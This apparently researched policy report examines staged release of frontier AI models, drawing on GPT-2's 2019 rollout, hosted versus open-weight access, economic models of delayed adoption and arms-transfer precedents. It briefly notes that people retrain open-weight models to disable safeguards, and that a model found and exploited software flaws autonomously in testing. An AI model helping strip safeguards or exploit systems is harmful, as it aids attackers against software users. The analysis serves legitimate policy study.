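# Staged release of frontier AI capabilities to allies and rivals

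## What does it mean to release an AI capability in stages?

A staged release gives a new AI capability to one group of users after another, or in successively stronger versions, with a decision before each new step about whether to proceed. The term dates from 2019, when OpenAI released a text-writing model in four sizes over nine months. In 2026 developers used the method for models that can find and exploit software flaws, and governments began to take an interest in who received those models first.

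This report covers frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" to mean capable of a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. For example, the same model can draft a letter and read and write code. A trained model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it.

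Most users have hosted access, which means they send requests to a model on the provider's servers instead of holding a copy. The provider can log what they do, limit it or cut them off. Hosted access is called vetted access if the provider first checks who the users are and what they want the model for. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and the provider has no control over the downloaded copies. This affects safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), people have retrained many open-weight models to carry out harmful tasks or to disable the safeguards.

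### One skill for repair and for attack

Safeguards work poorly when the same request can be useful or harmful, as is often the case in software security. Suppose a program reserves memory for 100 characters and never checks whether a user has typed 200. To find the mistake, someone has to read the code, guess where it goes wrong and construct an input that makes the program crash. The program's maintainer needs that input to confirm the flaw and test the repair, and an intruder needs it to start an attack.

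Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports the same overlap in Claude Mythos Preview, its 2026 model. Anthropic did not train the model specifically to exploit flaws, but general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy made it better at both patching and exploiting them. In one test, Anthropic ran its models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into a collection of software. Two earlier Claude models each caused a single crash at the third tier of severity, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth tier, full control of the program's execution, on ten fully patched targets. Anthropic was testing its own model, but the UK's AI Security Institute, in an evaluation that OODA Loop reproduced, also saw the model discover and exploit vulnerabilities autonomously once testers had directed it to do so and given it network access.

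A filter can do little to distinguish defenders from attackers when they ask an AI model to find the flaws in a file, because the file's maintainer and an intruder with a copy would make the same request. Once they have found a flaw, a defender has to build and test a patch, whereas an attacker only has to turn the flaw into a weapon. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI release, bases much of its argument on this difference. The difference also explains the interest in giving defenders the AI model first.

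### What a developer can stage

A release can vary in who gets access, which abilities are switched on, what form the access takes, and when each step happens. These are separate choices, though real releases usually combine them.

Developers can stage a release by limiting who gets access first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* gave Claude Mythos Preview first to launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The first users' head start lasts until everyone else has the capability. Developers can also limit which abilities they release. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) cites Google's cloud service for analysing images, whose facial recognition works only on a particular set of celebrities. The form of access can be staged too. In 2022, Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator,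 Stable Diffusion, and planned to release the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days into the hosted stage (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). Developers can also spread releases over time, as OpenAI did with its four releases of GPT-2, which were each about three months apart.

The form of release, whether hosted access or published weights, limits the other choices in a staged release. A provider of hosted access can add or remove users, switch an ability off or postpone the next stage. Once the weights are out, anyone who has them can pass them on and retrain the model to remove whatever limits the developer built in, so decisions about users and abilities lose most of their effect. The form also limits the gate, which is the decision between two stages to widen access, hold or withdraw, together with the evidence that decision requires, because withdrawal is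 a real option only while access is hosted.

"Allies" and "rivals" here mean states, together with the firms and agencies under their jurisdiction. The terms don't refer to commercial competitors. Google, for example, builds models that compete with Anthropic's, but it was among the launch partners of Project Glasswing. Firms such as software companies and banks are included because they are subject to the law of the country where they are based, and that country may be able to direct what they do with a capability or with the flaws they find.

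It also matters who makes the decision. A developer that stages a release voluntarily chooses users by its own criteria, sets the terms by contract and can change its decision at any time. A government order binds the developer by law and may rest on criteria the developer would not have used, such as a user's nationality. A government request that a company finds it prudent to grant falls between the two. OpenAI held its model GPT-5.6 to a limited preview in June 2026 at the US government's request, according to *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026), an opinion piece in Chicago Policy Review.

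### GPT-2, February to November 2019

The original staged release was entirely the developer's choice. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given a line or two, GPT-2 could often continue coherently for a page. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed uses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI published a version about a twelfth of the full size and withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

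In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce and publish the results. It hoped that its approach would reduce the number of organisations able to do so at first and give the field time to discuss the matter. It did not claim that this would keep the capability from anyone for long.

The phrase "staged release" first appeared with the second step, in May. The table lists all four steps, with the credibility scores that respondents in a Cornell University survey gave to text from the three larger model sizes.

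| Month (2019) | Parameters | Credibility, out of 10 | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Sample outputs from all four sizes; a simple detector of GPT-2 text |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | A report on the release; a model agreement for sharing with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | A stronger detector; an updated report |

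*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that between release stages, OpenAI staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They sorted possible abusers by skill and means, from curious or ideologically motivated amateurs, through programmers who could build a spam tool, to well-resourced groups such as state-sponsored hackers. They also talked to security experts and policymakers in defence and intelligence.

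Four outside institutions studied the larger models. Cornell examined how readers respond to the models' text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined use by terrorists and extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. The standard partnership agreement barred partners from passing the model to third parties. It also required them to report on their research every four weeks and to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it, so that the company could review it for safety.

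The monitoring found little evidence of misuse. Some people on the forums discussed misusing GPT-2, but the discussion had declined by mid-May, and the participants showed limited understanding of the technology. In November OpenAI reported talk of spam and phishing but no strong evidence of actual misuse. These findings are decent evidence about amateurs but much weaker evidence about the groups with the most resources, because Solaiman and colleagues wrote that state-level actors are difficult to monitor and knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2.

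The partners' results were mixed. Middlebury's researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, or trained it further, on extremist material from four ideologies and found that the resulting models could write consistent propaganda for each. Cornell's scores rose by 0.65 points between the second and third model sizes but by only 0.19 between the third and the largest, and OpenAI cited that small last increase as a reason to release the largest model. In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector would need an accuracy of at least 99.9 per cent for actual use. The detector it published in November reached only about 95 per cent, but the company released the largest model anyway.

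It is hard to say what would have stopped the staged release of GPT-2. In its May update, OpenAI listed factors behind that month's release, such as how easily people could use each size to produce coherent text, how soon others might replicate the model and what experts advised, but it gave no threshold for any of them. In August it said that a partner's finding, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan for the final release, but it did not say how much of either would be enough.

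By November, withholding the largest model did little to restrict access to its capabilities. In August, after OpenAI had released the third size, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published *OpenGPT-2* with the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter replica they had trained at Brown University. Two master's students with no prior experience in language modelling did the work, using computing time worth about $50,000 at cloud prices. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and rebuilt the training data from links that Reddit users had posted. On most of the test datasets, the replica predicted text about as well as the original.

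They argued for publishing because many others could also replicate GPT-2, and because large language models were the best available means of recognising text that such models had written. Not everyone in their position agreed. OpenAI had by then spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Solaiman and colleagues mention Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, who planned to publish his version but decided against it after talking to other researchers. OpenAI withheld its largest model for nine months, but because one group did publish, the public had an equivalent after about six. By November others had released still larger models, and OpenAI said it was completing its staged release to give the field a full test case.

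In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen said that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staging was of little use for a model so easy to replicate, but might be valuable as a precedent. Huyen's view seems to fit the record best. OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse even in the months after the replica appeared, so the earlier lack of such evidence cannot be attributed to withholding the model. The episode produced a working procedure, with partners, monitoring and published findings, but did not really test whether that procedure prevents harm.

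### From downloads to hosted access

OpenAI released each public stage of GPT-2 as downloadable weights, which it could not have recalled if the monitoring had found something alarming. Shevlane's "structured access" addresses this problem. A model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Under structured access, the developer lets people use the tool, usually on the developer's own servers, but withholds the information needed to modify or rebuild it. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The developer can also revoke an ability that turns out to be unsafe, which is far harder after the software has spread.

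Solaiman, first author on OpenAI's 2019 report, later described the release options as a gradient with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based through a programming interface, downloadable and fully open. More open releases are easier for outsiders to audit and study, and they concentrate power less, but their misuse is harder to control. Staged release is perhaps better understood as movement along the gradient than as one of its levels, since a model can start closed and end downloadable, as GPT-2 did.

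### Why states took an interest in 2026

Nationality mattered little in the staged release of GPT-2, but it matters more for a model that finds flaws in software. Countries run much of the same software, so one whose banks and ministries are waiting for access is exposed to flaws that others may already have found. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a 2026 paper on Britain's position, argues that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence and can be revoked. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) concludes from the record of disclosed flaws that restricted release creates an asymmetry in software security between firms in different countries. The US government imposed a restriction itself in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two models already on the market. The order lasted 18 days. Because it applied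 to foreign nationals, it shut out British users along with Chinese ones, which gave allies reason to want guarantees against sudden withdrawal. Chicago Policy Review expects the dispute to continue, with allies bargaining over such guarantees, better models and shorter delays.

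## Why release in steps rather than all at once or not at all?

Allies who have to wait for a model stay exposed in the meantime, but a supplier has three main reasons to make them wait. A limited release can show whether a capability is harmful before the supplier does anything irreversible. It also gives defenders time to prepare. And it gives the supplier leverage, because recipients who want the next stage have a reason to follow the terms of the current one.

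Each reason for releasing in steps has a drawback. If a capability turns out to be harmless, taking time to learn about it will have delayed the benefit to everyone else. Giving some defenders a head start leaves the others with less protection, and using access as leverage makes those who have to wait resentful.

### Option value

Economists first worked out the case for learning before acting by studying land development. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in its natural state. Building destroys the wilderness permanently, while waiting a year keeps both options open. If the planner may learn more about the land's value in the meantime, waiting is worth more than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits suggests. Arrow and Fisher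 called this extra worth quasi-option value. It arises even for a planner who has no dislike of risk and cares only about average outcomes.

The OECD, which advises governments on economic policy, defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Delay has this value only when the planner is uncertain about the outcome, can learn more by waiting, and could not correct a mistake after acting.

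Publishing a model's weights is clearly irreversible. Hosted access is only partly irreversible, because a provider can cut off a user but can't take back the flaws that the user has already used the model to find.

The comparison with wild land does not hold for how information arrives. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the 1974 paper assumed that information comes with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. In a pilot release, the supplier learns by letting people use the capability, so it has to accept some of the risk to find out how large that risk is.

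### A worked example

Suppose a release is worth 60 if the capability is harmless and −200 if it is harmful, with a 0.2 chance of harm. These numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary. Releasing to everyone immediately is worth 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 200 = 8 on average, and withholding is worth 0. If those are the only choices, the supplier should release and accept a one-in-five chance of losing 200.

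The supplier could first run a pilot with a small group of users. If the capability is harmful, the pilot does a tenth of the full harm, which is 20, and has a 0.7 probability of revealing the harm. If the capability is harmless, the pilot delays the full release, which reduces the benefit by 5. The supplier stops if the pilot reveals harm and otherwise goes on to full release.

| Outcome | Probability | Payoff | Contribution to the average |
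|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, full release after the pilot | 0.80 | 60 − 5 = 55 | 44.0 |
| Harmful, pilot reveals it, release stops | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | −20 | −2.8 |
| Harmful, pilot misses it, full release | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | −200 | −12.0 |
| Staged release overall | 1.00 | | 29.2 |

Staged release has an expected value of 29.2, compared with 8 for immediate release. The pilot prevents a loss of 180 whenever it catches a harmful capability. On average, this adds 25.2 and the delay subtracts 4.

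Now suppose the pilot copy can leak, and that a leak brings the full harm of 200 even after the supplier has stopped. This changes only the middle outcome in the table, because the other two end in full release. With a leak chance of 0.5, the average loss in the middle outcome rises from 20 to 110 and staging is worth 16.6. If a leak is certain, the loss is 200 and staging is worth 4. Staging is also worth 4 if the pilot never leaks but reveals nothing, because every harmful capability then goes on to full release. In both of these last two cases, staging loses its whole advantage and does worse than immediate release by the average loss from the delay.

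The two problems also compound each other. If *d* is the chance that the pilot reveals harm and *L* is the chance of a leak, staging is worth 4 + 36 × *d* × (1 − *L*). It beats immediate release only if *d* × (1 − *L*) is more than one-ninth. If *d* is 0.7, staging is better as long as *L* is below about 84 per cent.

However, this tolerance for leaks depends on the odds of harm. If the chance of harm is 0.3 instead of 0.2, immediate release is worth −18, so a supplier without a pilot would withhold. A pilot that can't leak is worth 16.3, which makes release worthwhile. But if the chance of a leak is above about 43 per cent, the supplier would do better to withhold, and if a leak is certain, the pilot is worth −21.5. Secure pilots matter most for capabilities that a supplier would otherwise withhold.

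The example leaves out false alarms, rivals' own progress, and benefits to defenders. If the pilot flagged one harmless capability in ten as harmful and the supplier stopped for good, staging would be worth 4.4 less. A rival that soon builds an equivalent can do the harm whether or not the supplier stops, so its progress acts much like a leak, and withholding is no longer worth 0. Benefits to defenders could change the answer completely. If the pilot's users repair enough flaws to halve the harm, even a pilot that reveals nothing is worth 24.

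### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for going slowly

The example involves one decision after one pilot. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to a whole economy over decades. They study how quickly its sectors should adopt a technology such as generative AI, rather than who should receive a model first, but both questions involve the same trade-off between benefit now and information later.

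The model economy has many sectors, which all start with an old technology and can switch to a new one. The new technology's output grows faster, but it may also turn out to have many harmful uses (a "disaster"). If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability, and some of those sectors can't switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen. Society learns only by waiting, and each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen.

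A planner who weighs all of society's gains and losses should switch a sector when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. With one parameter set to 1, as in the authors' numerical example, the condition is:

N − O > μ × λ × η × [ O/(ρ − g) + (δ − 1) × N/(ρ − h) ]

N and O are what the sector would produce with the new and the old technology, and they grow at rates h and g. The planner currently puts the probability of a disaster at μ, and if one is coming, it arrives at rate λ. The chance that the sector can't switch back is η, the discount rate is ρ, and δ is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output. The left side is the gain from switching now. On the right, the first three terms give the chance that a disaster strikes now and leaves the sector stuck, and the bracket is the value society would then lose.

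As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and N pulls ahead of O, so the condition eventually holds in every sector, starting with those where the potential damage is smallest. Adoption is therefore gradual. Under fairly weak assumptions, it starts slowly and accelerates once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

In the numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 per cent. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to happen, and half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it if one happened. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8 per cent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year and the old one at 2 per cent, but almost 60 years if the new one grows at 3.8 per cent.

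A faster-growing technology should spread more slowly if the damage it could do is large, for two reasons. Damage grows along with capability, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Most of the technology's benefit also comes in the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little of it. If a sector's damage is smaller than its output from the new technology, faster growth speeds up adoption, though adoption should still be gradual.

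These decades do not indicate how long a software release should take. They result largely from the inputs, in which the new technology starts out no better than the old and gains on it by only 0.6 or 1.8 percentage points a year, while its dangers become apparent over decades. Only the direction of the argument applies to software. The authors call the paper a first attempt and urge caution in interpreting it.

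They also compare the planner with private firms, which count only part of the damage they may do to others. These firms adopt the technology too early, and sometimes in the wrong order, starting with the most dangerous uses. One remedy is a regulatory sandbox, in which low-risk sectors choose freely while high-risk sectors wait until a set date. For AI models, this is an argument against letting the developer alone set the pace. The sandbox is less useful for choosing the first users, because it starts where the potential damage is smallest, whereas a programme such as Project Glasswing starts with organisations whose software matters most.

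### What would overturn the result

The case for gradual adoption depends largely on some sectors being unable to switch back after a disaster. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, so the right side of the condition would also be zero, and each sector should adopt as soon as the new technology is better. The authors also accept that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation can prevent misuse.

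The speed of adoption also depends on whether damage grows with capability. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman rerun the example with damages that stay fixed while the technology improves. Adoption is then much faster, and a higher growth rate speeds it up. They argue that growing damages better describe most of the feared harms of generative AI. That seems right for software flaws, since a model that can take full control of a program does more damage in the wrong hands than one that can only crash it.

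The most serious objection concerns how society learns about harm. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) responds to an earlier version of the paper and says it assumes "lab learning", in which evidence of harm accumulates even if nobody uses the technology. He contrasts this with learning by doing, where harms emerge only through real use. In his two-period model, the chance of detecting harm in the first period equals the share of possible users who have adopted the technology.

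The table compares his first-period results with what the same planner would do if learning were impossible. An optimist is a planner who would adopt given the current odds, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By doing | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for some pessimists |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

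A pessimist may therefore adopt a technology at an expected loss to find out whether the pessimism is justified. This is a reason to prefer some release over none, but not necessarily a reason to run a small pilot. Under Gans's assumption, a pilot with a tenth of the users would detect harm only a tenth of the time. In the worked example above, that would make staging worth 7.6, slightly less than immediate release.

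So a pilot has to reveal more than its size would suggest. Developers can help by choosing users who know what to look for, logging what they do and requiring them to report. The four outside institutions that studied GPT-2, for example, looked for particular harms. Gans notes that lab work also has limits, because it can identify a technology's direct effects but not how people adapt to it. A test can show that a model finds flaws without showing whether criminals will use it.

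In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning together. A firm decides how far to scale up a technology, which it can't later scale down. The regulator doesn't know everything the firm learns or exactly what the firm wants. The policy with the best worst-case guarantee is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may have scaled by each date. The regulator resets the cap as evidence comes in, and going slowly at first preserves the option of halting later.

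This is close to a staged release with a gate between stages. Among the policies with that guarantee, it is also the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. The result assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap, which is doubtful if the technology is also advancing in another country. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a 2026 paper on pacing AI, places models of that situation in a separate literature on races, in which the rival chooses its own strategy.

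### Time for defenders

Koh and Sanguanmoo mention another reason to go slowly: it gives people time to reduce the harm. This holds even if the supplier has nothing to learn because everyone already knows exactly what the model can do. Its first users can still spend the head start repairing their software.

*The Oracle's Gambit* estimates what staged release might be worth for models that find software flaws. In its scenario, a defender and an attacker each take one action a week. The defender has more steps to complete, and even after a patch ships, users take time to install it. The attacker can also work backwards from a shipped patch to an exploit. The developer can release a new model to both sides at once, withhold it from both, or give it to the defender some weeks early.

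A better model hardly helps the defender if the attacker gets it too. Moving both sides from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to Claude Mythos Preview cuts the defender's expected losses only from 13.79 to 13.22 and raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has its predecessor, expected losses fall to 9.47 and the attack frequency to 0.26. The defender therefore gains mainly from being ahead, and in the paper's main case the best head start is 24 weeks.

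That figure is less reliable than the direction of the result. The success rates for each action come from five experts simulated with an OpenAI language model, and the authors chose the penalty for delay instead of measuring it. When they varied the success rates at random, some head start was still the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of models. But they also assume that the attacker gets nothing better until the head start ends, so their analysis leaves out leaks and a rival's own work.

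In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) drops that assumption. Early access helps only if the chosen defenders put their protection in place before the general release and before an attacker finds a substitute for the model. Suppose that defenders need two years on average and a capable attacker needs three months. A one-year head start then has about an 11 per cent chance of working, and extending it indefinitely would barely raise that chance. Under Commey's illustrative baseline, defenders need about five months and attackers about a year, and the chance of success can reach 72 per cent. Knowing the length of a head start is therefore of little use without also knowing how fast the defenders work.

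This approach disadvantages defenders outside the programme. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal a model or buy access through an intermediary, while a small firm or a volunteer maintainer usually can't. If attackers find substitutes faster than these defenders do, restriction gives the attackers better access. Mosk reports that firms with early access to Mythos Preview more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it.

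General release also equips amateurs who had no other route to the capability, so unequal protection is not a decisive reason to choose it. Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a head start for defenders followed by general release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Each does best under some assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, open weights with safeguards do best in 43.6 per cent and the head start in 31.3 per cent. These shares depend heavily on the input ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. Controlled access does best where amateur misuse would be severe and capable attackers are slow to find substitutes.

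### Leverage over recipients

A supplier that releases a capability in stages can set conditions at each stage, whereas one that releases everything at once can set them only once. At each stage, the supplier could ask recipients to report how they used the capability, promptly repair the flaws they found, or promise not to pass it on. OpenAI, for example, asked its GPT-2 partners for regular reports and barred them from sharing the model. Recipients have more reason to comply if a breach would mean losing access to the next stage as well as the current one.

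This works only while there is a next stage that recipients want and can't get elsewhere. The leverage ends at the last stage if the weights are published, but it can continue under hosted access because the provider can still withdraw the service. The threat to withhold access also has to be believable. If the supplier earns money from each new customer, or needs an ally's help in finding flaws, recipients may reasonably expect it to proceed whatever they do. Koh and Sanguanmoo require that a regulator have no reason to abandon its policy later. The same condition is a good test of a supplier's threats.

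Resentment is harder to measure than delay or unequal protection, and none of these models estimates it. Commey comes closest, by letting the benefits of a release policy turn negative if the policy creates surveillance, dependency or exclusion. Hosted access can create all three, because the provider may see what a foreign bank or ministry asks the model and can cut off its access. British users experienced some of this under the Commerce Department's order of June 2026.

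Resentful recipients who fear being cut off have a reason to build their own models or buy from another supplier. Once they do, the original supplier loses its leverage over them and probably can no longer see how they use the capability. An excluded rival has the same incentive and less to lose, so any deal trading access for restraint would be harder to enforce. How much a supplier can ask for therefore depends on how long recipients would need to find a substitute and whether they trust it to deliver the next stage if they keep to the terms.

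## What do arms transfers show about handing over capability in steps?

Arms exporters learned how to keep leverage over recipients long before anyone released software in stages. A state that exports a fighter aircraft decides who may see the technical data, which version a buyer may have, how the buyer may use it and who will repair it. The state can halt the transfer at any of these points. The United States publishes much of its procedure, and its past dealings show how well such controls work when a recipient builds its own weapon (Britain), buys from a rival (Turkey) or is fighting a war (Ukraine).

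### The American controls

In a directive on technology release, the Department of Defense (2014) said it aimed to build up allies' capacity while keeping the US technological lead and protecting critical technology from diversion to potential adversaries. These goals are in tension, because a partner with better weapons also has more technology to lose or pass on.

Arms transfers start with decisions about sharing information. Under the National Disclosure Policy, US officials may share classified military information with a foreign government only if the United States clearly benefits. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which manages government-to-government arms sales, has reviewers check early whether a country is eligible under the policy or would need an exception. A 2026 addition to its manual, *Releasability Requirements Before AECA Section 36(b) Congressional Notification*,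 identifies the reviews that must come before the government notifies Congress of a sale. Officials must also avoid giving a foreign government the false impression that classified equipment will be available. This is sensible because a buyer that has begun to plan around a weapon will react badly to a refusal.

The Pentagon carries out the national security reviews but cannot approve a transfer. According to the Defense Security Cooperation University (2024), which trains the officials involved, only the State and Commerce Departments can approve one. In a voluntary AI release, by contrast, the developer both assesses the risk and makes the decision.

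A supplier can also sell a weaker version of a weapon. The United States, for example, has exported Abrams tanks without the depleted-uranium armour that its own army uses. Or the supplier can restrict only one function. In 2022, the Pentagon reportedly altered the rocket launchers it sent to Ukraine so that they could not fire longer-range missiles.

Buyers then accept conditions. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *End Use Monitoring*, a chapter of the manual, lists the main ones. A recipient must use the weapons only for their intended purpose, get written US consent before passing them to anyone else, protect them about as well as the United States would, and let US officials observe how it uses them.

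These promises have some force because a modern aircraft needs parts, software and technical help for decades, and the supplier can refuse any new delivery. Under a policy memo from the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, the releasing authority must still decide case by case whether to share repair information with buyers that have no other viable means of maintaining their American equipment.

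However, cutting off spare parts takes effect slowly. The United States delivered 79 F-14 fighters to Iran before the 1979 revolution, then stopped supplying parts. Iran kept some of the fleet flying for decades by stripping parts from other aircraft, buying them on the black market and making its own.

The last control is end-use monitoring, in which the supplier checks that a recipient holds and uses the weapons as agreed. The Congressional Research Service (2020) describes two programmes, the Pentagon's Golden Sentry for government-to-government sales and the State Department's Blue Lantern for sales by companies. US law requires only "reasonable assurance" that recipients are complying, and only as far as practicable.

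Golden Sentry has two levels of monitoring. For most equipment, US officers stationed in the country record what they happen to see during base visits and other contacts, at least once a quarter. Enhanced monitoring covers items whose loss would do serious damage, such as those that contain secret technology or encryption, or missiles that a terrorist could carry and hide. American personnel count every one of these items by serial number each year and inspect the recipient's storage sites. Outside war zones, the United States may not deliver such an item until it has certified the storage site, with a few exceptions such as night-vision devices. This certification is a gate in the sense used for staged release, because it has a stated requirement and relies on evidence that an inspector can collect.

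### Britain and the bomb, 1946 to 1958

Britain's case is the closest of the three to a transfer of model weights because it concerns knowledge more than hardware. British and American scientists built the first atomic bombs together under an agreement that Churchill and Roosevelt signed in Quebec in 1943. In August 1946 the US Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, which banned sharing information about nuclear weapons with any other country. Few members of Congress knew about the Quebec agreement. Britain had not broken any condition, but it lost access to further work on a capability it had helped to produce.

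In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build an atomic bomb independently. Cooperation with the United States returned in limited steps. An understanding of January 1948 allowed some technical exchange but excluded weapons. Talks about going further collapsed in early 1950, when Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked in the American bomb laboratory as part of the British team and had passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Britain tested a bomb in October 1952. Two years later Congress allowed allies to learn the size, weight and effects of American weapons, so that they could plan and train with them, but not how to make them.

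The last step came after Britain tested a megaton-range hydrogen bomb in November 1957. In July 1958 Congress amended the law so that the United States could share weapon designs and non-nuclear parts with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. It let them exchange design information, let Britain buy a reactor for its first nuclear submarine, and barred each from passing what it received to others without permission. A further amendment in 1959 covered nuclear materials and more weapon parts.

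The "substantial progress" rule kept the extra risk low. The United States gave its most dangerous knowledge only to a country that had shown it could build nuclear weapons without it, so the transfer created no new nuclear power. But the rule also rewards an ally for building a weapon that the supplier would have preferred to keep to itself. The United States refused to share for twelve years, but Britain built its own weapons anyway, and the United States had little say in what Britain built.

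British skill and the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 both contributed to the change. After Sputnik, Eisenhower wanted closer scientific cooperation among allies, regardless of what Britain had tested. The case shows that a determined ally with the right scientists can outlast a refusal, but not how many less capable countries the same refusal held back.

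### Turkey and the F-35

Turkey joined the programme to develop the F-35 fighter in 2002. It planned to buy 100 aircraft, and its firms made more than 900 of the parts. In 2017 it agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. US officials feared that an S-400 operating near F-35s would gather data on how to detect them and that Russia would obtain the data.

The United States ended Turkey's part in the F-35 programme in stages. In April 2019 it stopped shipping F-35 equipment to Turkey. In June it said it would end the training of Turkish pilots unless Turkey abandoned its purchase of the Russian S-400 by 31 July. The first S-400 parts landed near Ankara on 12 July, and five days later the White House announced Turkey's removal from the programme.

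Turkey formally received its first F-35s at a ceremony in Texas in June 2018, but the aircraft stayed in the United States while Turkish pilots trained. The United States could therefore withhold them without having to recover any from Turkey, and the U.S. Air Force later bought eight of the aircraft meant for Turkey. A developer that offers hosted access is in much the same position, because it keeps the model weights on servers it controls.

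The condition was also unusually clear. Turkey knew which act would make it lose the aircraft, and everyone could see the transport planes arrive. OpenAI set no such condition for GPT-2, and a user who breaks the terms of a software service can often do so unseen.

Removing Turkey from the F-35 program protected the aircraft's secrets but failed as leverage. Turkey test-fired the S-400 in 2020 and kept it even after the United States sanctioned its arms-procurement agency that December. It also continued to develop its own fighter, which first flew in February 2024. The Pentagon expected to spend at least $500 million on replacing the Turkish firms, and some of their parts went into new F-35s long after 2019 because substitutes were not ready. A supplier that depends on a recipient's factories, or on its help in finding software flaws, should expect similar expense and delay if it cuts that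 recipient off.

### Ukraine, 2022 to 2024

In the British and Turkish cases the supplier worried mainly about the recipient, but Ukraine's suppliers also worried about how a rival would react. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Western governments wanted to help Ukraine defend itself without starting a war between Russia and NATO, and they supplied weapons in a long series of steps.

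| Date | Step | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Javelin anti-tank and Stinger anti-aircraft missiles | A few kilometres |
| April 2022 | American 155 mm howitzers | Up to 30 km |
| June 2022 | HIMARS rocket launchers | 80 km |
| December 2022 | Promise of Patriot air defences, which arrived in April 2023 | – |
| January 2023 | Promises of Bradley and Marder fighting vehicles, then of Challenger, Leopard and Abrams tanks | – |
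| February 2023 | Promise of ground-launched small-diameter bombs | 150 km |
| May 2023 | British Storm Shadow missiles; American support for training pilots on F-16 fighters | Over 250 km (Storm Shadow) |
| October 2023 | First Ukrainian use of ATACMS, an American ballistic missile, in a shorter-range version | 165 km |
| April 2024 | American disclosure that longer-range ATACMS had arrived | 300 km |
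| May 2024 | American permission to hit targets just inside Russia, near Kharkiv | – |
| August 2024 | First F-16s in Ukrainian service | – |
| November 2024 | American permission to fire ATACMS into Russia | 300 km |

Ukraine received weapons and full permission to use them at different times. It had the longer-range ATACMS for about seven months before it was allowed to fire them into Russia. Similarly, an AI provider might give a user a model with some of its abilities switched off.

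In *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023), Janice Gross Stein, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, calls the American approach "learning by doing". She argues that Russia tried to deter the West by keeping everyone unsure what might trigger a nuclear response, and that the United States tried to reduce that uncertainty. President Biden first said that the United States would not fight Russia unless Russia attacked it or its allies, would not try to remove Putin, and would not encourage or enable Ukrainian strikes beyond Ukraine's borders. He also warned of severe consequences if Russia used a nuclear weapon.

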